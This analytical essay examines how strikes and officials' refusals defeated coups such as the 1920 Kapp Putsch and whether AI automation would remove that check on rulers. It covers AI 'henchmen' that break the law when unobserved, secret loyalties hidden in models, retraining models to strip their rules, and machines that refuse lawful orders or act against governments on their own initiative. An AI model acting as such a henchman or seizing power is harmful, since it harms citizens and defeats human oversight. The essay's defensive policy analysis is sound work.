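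Kapp tried to win over the unions with seats in his government. When their leader, Carl Legien, declined, Kapp threatened strike leaders and pickets with summary execution. Soldiers fired on strikers and demonstrators in several places, using machine guns in Berlin, but the strike went on. On Wednesday 17 March Kapp gave up. Lüttwitz tried to carry on as military dictator, but his commanders deserted him. The brigade marched out the next day and shot 12 people dead when a crowd at the Brandenburg Gate booed.

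### How much of this the strike achieved

Brecht gave equal credit for the coup's failure to its shallowness, the resistance of the workers and the loyalty of most state secretaries, the top officials in the ministries. He was an official himself and wrote more than forty years later, so he may have flattered his colleagues. Many officials in the eastern provinces went over to Kapp. The Prussian government later removed 88 county heads and six higher-ranking administrators for their readiness to follow him. Many senior officials elsewhere sympathized with the coup but waited to see who would win. Kapp, like Yoon Suk Yeol in Seoul, needed people to carry out his orders, so their waiting hurt him almost as much as refusal would have.

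The army first refused to defend the elected government and then, as a body, did nothing to stop the coup, although some officers refused Kapp's orders, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin*. In Dresden the regional commander would neither work with Kapp nor back Ebert unconditionally, and the ministers thought it safer to move on to Stuttgart, where the troops were loyal. Kapp therefore had one reliable unit in the capital, the Ehrhardt Brigade, some Freikorps units elsewhere and an army that mostly watched. There were 2,400 strikers for every soldier in the brigade. If the whole army had fought for him, soldiers might have run some trains and driven more people back to work. The general strike defeated a coup that had few troops, and nobody knows whether it would have defeated one backed by the entire army.

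The strike also had harmful consequences that its organizers could not control. The unions kept it going until 23 March to demand a purge of the administration and the nationalization of key industries, and the government kept few of the promises it had made to end it. Workers in the Ruhr went on fighting, and the army put them down. Conrad cites an estimate by the historian Klaus Gietinger that at least 2,500 people died in the coup and the fighting that followed.

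### How quickly refusals and strikes act

Brecht's refusal took effect within minutes and needed only one person. An official who already knows where his duty lies can refuse before anyone has organized resistance. But a ruler can get around the refusal almost as quickly. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, resisted giving Elon Musk's cost-cutting team access to the federal government's payment system. Within days he had left, and the new Treasury secretary granted the access. This was a dispute inside an elected government, but the same thing could happen in a seizure of power. A single refusal delays a ruler by hours or days unless the replacements refuse too.

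Officials also need a legal reason to refuse. Brecht told Kapp's man that the constitutional chancellor had never asked him to serve Kapp. The constitutional president appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, so in Brecht's view officials could not use the same argument. Most ministry officials supported the president both times. Refusal by officials is therefore a good defense against an outsider who storms the Chancellery but a poor one against a leader who already holds office. Schneider writes that the republic's enemies drew that lesson from 1920 and set out to wear democracy down from inside.

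A strike acts more slowly. In 1920 it took two days to go from the first call to a national standstill, and two more to bring Kapp down. How long a strike needs depends on what the ruler has in store. Suppose he has stocks worth *D* days of normal output, needs a fraction *M* of normal output to hold on, and can keep a fraction *g* going without the strikers, using loyal staff, soldiers or machines. His stocks then last

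*D* / (*M* − *g*) days

With *D* at 6 days and *M* at 0.6, he lasts 10 days if *g* is zero, 20 days if *g* is 0.3 and 60 days if *g* is 0.5. If *g* is 0.6, he can wait forever. Strikers with a month's savings would win only if *g* were below 0.4. These figures are invented, but they show that automation weakens strikes gradually and from the beginning, whereas refusal by soldiers in the earlier model works almost as well as before until automation reaches the limit.

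It also makes a fast start more valuable, up to the limit. If a slow start lets the ruler add three days of stock, he lasts five days longer when *g* is zero and 30 days longer when it is 0.5. Past the limit, starting fast has no benefit.

Electricity is the exception, because nobody stores much of it. In May 1974 Protestant workers in Northern Ireland struck against a new government in which Protestant and Catholic parties shared power. Power station staff cut the supply, and the British army, whose soldiers obeyed orders throughout, concluded that it could not run the stations without the staff. The government fell after two weeks. The strike was not a model of civil resistance, because paramilitaries threatened people who tried to go to work, but it shows that a small group of workers can defeat a government with a loyal army. Doctors, teachers and civil servants in Myanmar struck in far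 larger numbers but failed to defeat the government there.

### The argument that AI will replace strikers

Forethought claims that AI could take over strikers' jobs, partly because it estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as good as a human expert, each working around the clock. The estimate assumes that such systems exist and need no more computation than a human brain. Under those assumptions, a ruler could replace strikers with copies of an AI system instead of persuading people to break the strike.

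Forethought also describes a lawful route to the same position. A popular president announces that AI will take over work across the executive branch, and requires the systems to put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and newspapers protest, but the courts let it proceed. When he later breaks the law, the people who would have refused to help him have already left.

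Replacing officials with software also changes how refusal works. In 1920 thousands of officials decided separately, and some sided with Kapp while others hid the stamps. If one AI system does all their work, it will treat an unlawful order the same way in every office. Either the whole administration will refuse or none of it will, depending on whether the system's instructions put the law or the ruler first. An official could still walk out with the cryptographic keys that authorize a decree or payment, the modern equivalent of Brecht's stamps, but an administrator loyal to the ruler could issue new ones the same morning.

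### The comparison with oil states

If states come to live mainly on taxes on AI profits, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, strikes will cost them less revenue. They note that about 60% of US national income goes to labor. If the government taxes wages and profits at the same rate, a strike by all workers threatens 60% of its revenue today, but would threaten only 20% if labor's share fell to that level and the machines kept producing.

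Governments that live on oil already get little of their income from taxing wages, and they can hand out jobs and subsidies and pay the security forces well. But they still depend on the smaller group of workers who produce the oil. When Iranian oil workers struck in the autumn of 1978, output fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to well under 2 million, and the Shah left the country in January 1979. In Venezuela, an oil strike that began in December 2002 cut output from about 3 million barrels a day to less than 1 million. President Hugo Chávez kept the army's support, imported fuel, dismissed about 18,000 employees and stayed in power. Whether a strike by a small group of essential workers succeeds seems to depend on what other problems the ruler faces.

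AI profits are also less convenient than oil for most rulers. Oil is under the ruler's own territory, while only a few countries have companies that earn large profits from AI. Governments elsewhere would be buying the service from abroad with ordinary tax revenue. The machines' output also needs buyers. Consumers account for about 70% of US economic output, by the paper's figures, and most of them have money because they work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that an economy might in time turn to serving machines. That may be possible eventually, but it would not help a ruler who seized power in 2027.

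People may also stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take. Kulveit and colleagues say this would help speed up replacement. For some years, however, it could make strikes more effective, because when fewer people know how to repair a turbine, those who do are harder to replace.

### The argument that AI will make rulers less secure

*Algorithmic A-Legality* expects automation to leave authoritarian states with many resentful citizens, and argues that this would hurt them because rulers who do not hold fair elections often justify themselves by delivering growth. AI promises growth by reducing the need for human labor, so the growth that justifies their rule also puts people out of work. Promising this growth also ties them to the booms and crashes of the world economy, which no government has managed to avoid. These states are also vulnerable because they govern largely by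 threatening people, and an AI agent that breaks the law cannot be frightened, tried or jailed.

The article relies on legal theory and offers no data, but evidence from oil states gives its argument some support. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. The government did not depend on taxing its citizens, but it would have had little reason to spend that much if it could safely ignore them.

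Resentment does not by itself give workers leverage. A train driver who has lost his job to software may be angrier than before, but he can no longer stop the trains. He still has time to protest, and a country full of people like him needs more policing, which raises the ruler's required capacity *R*. But whether those protests succeed again depends on soldiers or machines. *Algorithmic A-Legality* is therefore more convincing about why people would rise up than about why they would win.

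### What still needs people in 2026

Both arguments look some way ahead of what machines can do in 2026. The table gives rough judgments for a fairly rich country.

| Function | Who could refuse | When refusal starts to hurt | How far it runs without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrees and permits | Ministry officials | Hours | Software drafts and checks, officials decide disputed cases |
| Wages for soldiers and officials | Treasury and central bank staff | The next payday | Routine payments run by themselves, people authorize changes |
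| Taxes | Tax staff, employers | Weeks to months | Software assesses simple returns, employers still hand over the money |
| Electricity | Control rooms, plant and line crews | Minutes to weeks | Much remote control, people do the repairs |
| Trains | Drivers, signallers, mechanics | The same day | Some metro lines have no drivers, most railways need them |
| Food | Farm, warehouse and truck workers | Days | Machines in some warehouses, people drive nearly all the trucks |

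Officials already matter less for routine work than they did in 1920. The Reichsbank's clerks could withhold the soldiers' wages then by doing nothing. If the bank's payments had run on modern software, the soldiers might have been paid even with the staff at home, because someone would have had to act to stop the payments. Adding a new private army to the payroll, or paying out without a lawful budget, would still take someone with the right access. Refusal at a modern central bank therefore has to be more deliberate and come from fewer people, whom the ruler can identify and replace.

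Services that involve physical work remain much more dependent on staff. In the autumn of 2025, a budget dispute left American air traffic controllers working without pay for six weeks. As more of them stayed away, the government ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports, although most controllers were still working. Ukraine's army has had strong reasons to replace people and generous help from engineers, but its delivery robots still need operators and mechanics. These are indirect tests, since neither the airports nor the army lost all their people at once, but neither suggests that a government could yet run essential services during a general strike.

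Automated offices also need electricity. When Spain and Portugal lost power for most of a day in April 2025, trains stopped, and card payments and mobile phones failed in many places. Large data centers have generators, typically with fuel for a day or more, so a ruler could keep his AI officials running for a while and then ration power. But moving more of the state onto computers makes him more dependent on the people who keep the grid working.

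### How long each lever may last

Automation will probably weaken refusal by officials first, possibly even before refusal by soldiers. Much of an official's work is reading, writing and deciding, which software already does fairly well, and a government can lawfully automate it in the name of efficiency. For now, officials are protected mainly because ministries change slowly and many laws require a person to sign. A determined leader could remove much of that protection within one term of office.

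Strikes in power, transport and repair should stay effective for longer. By a rough calculation, 3 million robots could match the 12 million strikers of 1920 if they were equally capable, because a robot that works day and night puts in about as many hours as four people. Manufacturers shipped roughly 15,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. If output doubled every year and one country bought all of them, it would have 3 million during 2032. If the ruler could manage with 60% of the strikers' work, he would have enough a year earlier. The calculation favors the ruler, since no robot sold in 2026 can do most of these jobs and other countries would want robots too. But it may also overstate the time he would need, because he could use self-driving trucks and loyal staff, and a small country would need far fewer machines.

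On these assumptions, strikes in essential services remain a serious threat into the early 2030s and perhaps well beyond. Whether workers keep their leverage longer than soldiers do depends on whether the ruler is willing to kill. If he is, he may be able to do without soldiers' consent years before he can do without the workers', because the drones he would use to shoot picketers can't repair power lines. If he needs to arrest people alive, he needs robots with capable hands, which could probably do much of the strikers' work too.

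The assumption most likely to fail is that strikers can hold out against force. In 1920, Kapp threatened to shoot pickets but had too few soldiers to frighten 12 million strikers. A ruler with automated enforcement could identify every absent worker by the first evening and put an armed drone outside each power station. He would still depend on the crew inside, who know how to run a plant badly without being caught. But many strikers would go back to work, and a strike that spread across the country in two days, as in 1920, would have a better chance of succeeding before threats drove people back than one that began at a single plant.

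## Rules that would keep refusal possible

A striking power station crew can hold out longer if the drone outside the gate will not fire on them. That depends on how engineers built it, who can give it orders, and whether the law let the police buy it. Governments can settle these questions long before a strike. Proposals to keep refusal possible include training machines to reject unlawful orders, dividing control of them among many people, and limiting how much enforcement they may do.

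### Training machines to refuse

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government should serve their superiors only within the law. By AI agents they mean systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which no system could do when they wrote. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal instruction even if its boss stood to gain and nobody would find out. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

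Human officials avoid breaking the law partly because they could be imprisoned or sued. These penalties don't deter software, so an AI henchman would break the law whenever it expected its boss to get away with it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI warden forged the note, he might have nobody to sue, because software is not a legal person, the medical staff acted in good faith and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to bar AI agents from sensitive government posts unless they have demonstrably learned to follow the law.

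Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, which would not have covered cases nobody had foreseen. Current models can read statutes and judgments with some reliability, and can look up changes. The proposal to have machines check whether orders are lawful still suits office software better than weapons. A turret that fires at anything warm cannot work out whether a president has dissolved parliament lawfully, so the system that sends its orders would have to do the check.

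AI companies already publish rules for their models, in documents usually called model specs or constitutions, and train the models to follow them. O'Keefe and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading companies were instructing their agents to obey the law. But in April 2025 Forethought noted that some steps towards a coup, such as hiding a secret loyalty in a model, might not be illegal, and judged that developers had not designed their rules with coups in mind. In a 2026 post on government use of AI, Forethought listed a ban on helping to overthrow a civilian government among the rules that still needed detailed work. A ban that is too broad would make models refuse ordinary work, since planning a coup can look much like lobbying or military planning. Forethought's 2025 report recommends that companies also review logs of past use, because a plot may become visible only over many conversations.

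### When the law is unclear

People who seize power often claim to be acting lawfully. Yoon invoked a martial law power that South Korea's constitution gives the president. Myanmar's generals detained the president and had an army-nominated vice-president sign a state of emergency. Software that checked only for the right signature would have carried out the orders in both countries.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might act on eccentric conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent could not count on bribing the judge or getting a pardon, because neither makes an act legal. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court, which leaves little to base a prediction on. American presidents can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch,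 and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require software to reject them. If it could not, a president could have machines carry out an unlawful order by declaring it lawful. More than forty scholars discussed this research agenda in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not attempt to state a consensus.

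The best reply is to ask machines for much less legal judgment. Lawmakers could write a short list of acts that no order can justify, such as keeping elected members out of parliament, arresting judges or firing on citizens. Most seizures of power need at least one of these. Kwak Jong-geun knew without a court ruling that he should not drag lawmakers out of their chamber. Even a short list has difficult cases. A gunman may be inside the parliament, or a ruler may strip his opponents of their seats the day before and claim that they are no longer members. Forethought wants many independent teams to test military systems against a very wide range of such scenarios before deployment.

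### The danger of machines with a veto

An army that checks its orders against the law can also refuse a lawful order. In March 1920, machines that never used force at home would have been as useless to Germany's elected government as the generals who refused to stop the Ehrhardt Brigade. Refusal also doesn't protect against a plotter who has another force, even a small one.

Whoever tells the machines what the law is would also have enormous power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose ruling changes how every law-following system in the country behaves. They suggest that a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. An enemy who could forge a court order might do more damage than any judge, because he could switch off an automated army on the day he invaded.

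Designers can reduce these risks by letting machines refuse orders but never act against a government on their own initiative. If an AI system wrongly refuses an order, people have to do the job themselves, but if it wrongly arrests a president, it has carried out a coup. A standing court could also review each refusal within hours. Even an hour might be too long during an invasion, which is a good reason to apply stricter rules to force against a country's own citizens than to defense against foreign armies.

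### Dividing control

Forethought describes two ways to stop one person from commanding enough machines to take over. Under the first, each junior officer controls a small group of weapons, so a general can use a large force only by persuading his subordinates, as he must today. Under the second, a large group of machines acts together, but several people have to approve its orders, and a court might be able to veto them. Larger changes to the group's objective would need more approvals.

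The first design restores refusal in a way that is easy to calculate. If a country has *D* armed drones, no officer may control more than *c*, and a ruler needs a fraction *R* of the drones, he has to win over at least

*RD*/*c*

officers. With 10,000 drones, a limit of 50 and an *R* of 0.5, he needs 100 officers. With a limit of 5,000 he needs only one. A protest that makes officers hesitate can still work in the first case, even though no soldier faces the crowd. But the ruler may spend years choosing loyal officers, and a hundred are much easier to choose carefully than an army. Approval by several key holders, as in the earlier example of three keys out of five, has the same weakness.

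Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden instruction in one company's product cannot decide the outcome. Several suppliers are not enough if they all use one developer's AI to write their software, because that developer could compromise all of them. The less force a plotter needs, the more suppliers a country needs. If three companies each supply a third of the machines, no one company can give a plotter half of them, but any of them can give him a tenth. If a tenth is enough on the first night, a country would need at least eleven equal suppliers, which is unrealistic. Fewer would be enough only if the people controlling the other machines were willing to use them against the plotter.

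Buying from several companies also makes it easier to ignore any one of them. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on use, it had other developers under contract. Having several suppliers protects the public if one is disloyal, but it also weakens the limits a scrupulous supplier sets. Those limits are therefore safer in a law that binds every supplier than in one company's contract.

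Forethought also suggests a hard-coded off-switch that works even if the AI controlling the weapon fails or is disloyal. This has the same problem as the veto, because whoever holds the switch can disarm the state. Several people from different institutions would have to hold it, some of them out of the ruler's reach.

### Keeping enough people in the force

A legislature could also limit the automated share directly. The model gives a rough idea of how low the limit would have to be. Suppose lawmakers want refusal by three-quarters of the human force to be enough to stop a ruler. The automated share must then stay below

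1 − (1 − *R*)/0.75

If the ruler needs half of his full capacity, the limit is one-third. It falls to one-fifth if he needs 40%, and to about 7% if he needs 30%. If he needs a quarter or less, even a wholly human force would not meet the standard. Nobody knows *R*, the share he needs, in advance, so a cautious legislature would set the limit far below the point at which refusal stops working.

A rule that sets a minimum number of police officers would not be enough to keep refusal possible. Suppose a force of 100,000 keeps all its officers but buys machines that do the work of another 50,000. If a ruler can hold the country with the equivalent of 50,000 officers, he no longer needs any of the human ones. A staffing minimum therefore has to come with a limit on what the machines can do by themselves.

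Reserving particular jobs for people would be simpler. Forethought tentatively proposes that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human troops should deal with a domestic insurrection. The army could then be heavily automated at the border but almost entirely human at home. This rule would also handicap the army less in war than a general limit on machines. But the weapons would still exist, and a ruler might need only to change a setting to use them in the capital. Forethought's post suggests geofencing, which means building machines that do not work in certain places. That helps as long as the ruler cannot quickly remove the geofence, so lawmakers who distrust software would have to keep some kinds of machine out of the police and interior forces altogether.

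### Where the treaty talks stand

Campaigners want an international treaty to impose such limits. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) argued that a leader who tells soldiers to shoot their fellow citizens risks a revolt, and that autonomous weapons would free him from that worry. The group's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force, including that operators understand the weapon and can intervene. The treaty would ban weapons that by their nature lack such control and weapons that target people, and it would regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. It would apply to police in peacetime as well as to armies at war.

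The reference to police matters most for seizures of power. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and have focused on war. International human rights law already goes further on protest. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, whose experts interpret the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. The committee cannot enforce this, but a court or a police commander could cite it.

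On 4 September 2026, an expert group agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons (United Nations, 2026). The ICRC, the Red Cross committee that promotes the laws of war, considered them a sufficient basis for a binding treaty. In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The convention's 128 members met in Geneva the next month.

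Human Rights Watch and two allied groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Early on 21 November, the members compromised by giving the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules, but any member can block a decision, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

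Supporters could move the talks outside the UN process, as frustrated governments did in the 1990s to negotiate a ban on landmines. The United States never ratified that treaty, but over time it stopped deploying mines and cut its stockpiles, according to WGCU. A treaty can therefore influence states that don't join it, though a president planning to use drones against his own parliament is unlikely to care about his country's reputation for restraint.

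Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave remote-controlled drones legal, and a ruler with a few dozen loyal operators might need nothing more. Inspectors would also struggle to tell remote-controlled drones from autonomous ones, because a software update can turn one into the other. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in an attack. A treaty would do the most good by giving legislators a definition and a date to write into national law, so that courts and auditors could check what the police buy.

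### What a vote in the first hours could do

If machines check their orders against the law, fast resistance can stop them even if it sways no soldiers. An ordinary automated cordon in Seoul would have stayed in place despite the Assembly's vote, but a law-following one could have treated the vote as making its orders unlawful and withdrawn all at once. Suppose machines supply 60% of a ruler's enforcement and he needs 50%. He would survive even if every soldier refused. But if a vote stops all the machines, he has only 40% left and loses even if every soldier obeys.

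An automated system built to refuse unlawful orders would respond to different things than soldiers do. Such a system might refuse an order if it estimated more than an 80% chance that a court would find the order unlawful. Suppose its estimate is 40% before lawmakers vote on a declaration of martial law. If a unanimous vote against the declaration is ten times as likely when the declaration is unlawful as when it is lawful, the vote raises the estimate to 87% and the system refuses. A protest statement by opposition leaders might be only twice as likely when the declaration is unlawful, which would raise the estimate from 40% to 57%, and the system would keep obeying. A crowd of any size might affect the estimate only by helping lawmakers reach the chamber.

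The numbers are invented, but they suggest that people should hurry to get a quorum into a room, or a judge to sign an interim order, and then to prove the result to the machines. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove Yoon, which is far too slow for this purpose, though an emergency judge could rule overnight. A legislature could prepare by setting up secure remote voting and giving its speaker and clerks cryptographic keys to certify results. A ruler could cut the connection, so designers would have to decide what a machine does when it loses contact with parliament. If it stops, an enemy could disable it by jamming the signal, but if it keeps operating, the ruler could continue the coup by cutting parliament off.

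The machines must also let lawmakers into parliament. If a system enforced martial law until parliament voted but kept members out, the vote could not take place. That is another reason to put access to parliament on the short list of things no order can override. The ruler may also rush to get approval from a compliant judge or a session attended only by his supporters, so the system would need to apply the quorum rules and check whether members were free to attend.

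### If the ruler removes the rules

A ruler with his own copy of an AI model can have engineers retrain it. Forethought acknowledges that research staff retrain models all the time and that any retraining could produce a model that ignores its original rules. It recommends recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model (a short code that changes if anyone alters the model) and keeping copies in several safe places. Machines could also be built to start only if their software matches a fingerprint that several institutions have approved. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of chips that run only certified agents.

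These measures would not stop a determined government forever, but delaying it may be enough if it has only a few days to secure power. If changing the software took a week and required signatures from people outside the ruler's control, he could not do it during a crisis as short as the one in Seoul.

A leader plotting to seize power could get around such rules by first changing the software under some harmless pretext. Forethought replies that many potential plotters are opportunists who would never go to the trouble, and that powerful people have a reason to support safeguards because they do not know who will hold power next. The first point is plausible, since Yoon's plan was partly improvised and depended on troops who had not been told what it was. The second is less persuasive to a leader who already expects to control the machines than to legislators and generals, who would lose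 most if he did.

Governments also fear that rivals will automate faster. Forethought concedes that some rules would slow adoption and that protecting democracy is pointless if the democracy does not survive foreign competition. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a government that hesitated might soon feel forced to follow its competitors, which is partly why they prefer law-following agents to a ban on agents in government. This objection is strongest against limits on the total number of machines and much weaker against limits on their use at home, because a drone that cannot fire in its own capital works just as well at the frontier. But testing and extra approvals do take time, and officials in a war scare will want to skip them.

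### Why the pressure has to come early

A legal limit on automation is self-enforcing only while the automated share is below the point at which refusal stops working. Until then, a ruler who repeals the limit still needs people who could refuse to go along, but past that point he can ignore the law and everyone who objects. If the model is right, the public would also get little warning as that point approached.

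Even on modest assumptions, there is little time to adopt rules. If machines did 5% of a country's enforcement at the end of 2026 and the share doubled every year, it would pass one-third in the second half of 2029. The Geneva experts would have finished less than a year earlier, and governments would still have to adopt and ratify whatever they recommended. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned in November that safeguards would become harder to establish the longer states waited, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. Once police forces have bought the machines and dismissed the officers, a legislature that wants to restore the old balance has to pay to recruit and train people again.

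Rules are also easier to change before anyone depends on them. Forethought points out that in the United States, autonomous weapons fall only under a Defense Department directive, which a defense secretary could withdraw at any time. Congress has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year, and members can attach limits to them. Forethought proposes capping the autonomous force any one person may command, requiring officials to keep records of government AI use, and strengthening protection for whistleblowers who go to Congress. Scandals also create opportunities to pass new rules. After a Senate committee exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, Congress passed a law on surveillance. These opportunities may last only a few weeks, so it helps to have a draft ready.

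But it is hard to bring people into the streets over a procurement budget. No one has broken the law, and there is no general to denounce. Police commanders can say that the machines will immediately keep officers from getting hurt, while opponents can only warn of something that may never happen. Much of the relevant information is also secret. The easiest allies to find may be people with a direct interest, such as police unions that fear for their members' jobs and soldiers who do not want to be blamed for what a machine does.

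### False alarms

Most early warnings would be false alarms. Suppose that one government in 100 is preparing to seize power, and that a warning sign, such as the cancellation of a limit on how many drones one commander controls, appears in 80% of those cases and 10% of the others. About 7% of the signs would then be real, or one for every twelve false alarms. If a movement called people into the streets each time and lost a tenth of its remaining supporters after each false alarm, it would have 28% of its original supporters left after twelve.

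Organizers can wait for several signs before they ask for much. With the same figures, two independent signs raise the chance of a real plot to 39%, and three raise it to 84%. One sign might justify a lawsuit or a parliamentary question, and two might justify a public campaign and strike ballots. Only a third would justify calling everyone out on strike. In practice the signs would rarely be independent, since an honest government in a war scare might loosen several rules at once, so these percentages are too high. Waiting for a third sign also gives a real plotter more time, and some plotters may show only one sign.

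Demanding rules is less risky than accusing someone of plotting a coup, because the case for rules holds even if nobody is. If a country limits how many armed machines one person can command and its leader turns out to be honest, it has lost some efficiency, and the rule still binds his successor. Campaigners who ask for a limit on every government can be wrong about the present one without losing credibility, whereas those who warn of a coup that never comes may be ignored when one does. Campaigners can also agree publicly, well in advance, on the few events that would make them protest at once, such as soldiers closing parliament or a government disabling the restrictions on using its weapons at home. Officials would then know which steps would cause a crisis, and supporters would not have to argue about whether it was time to act.
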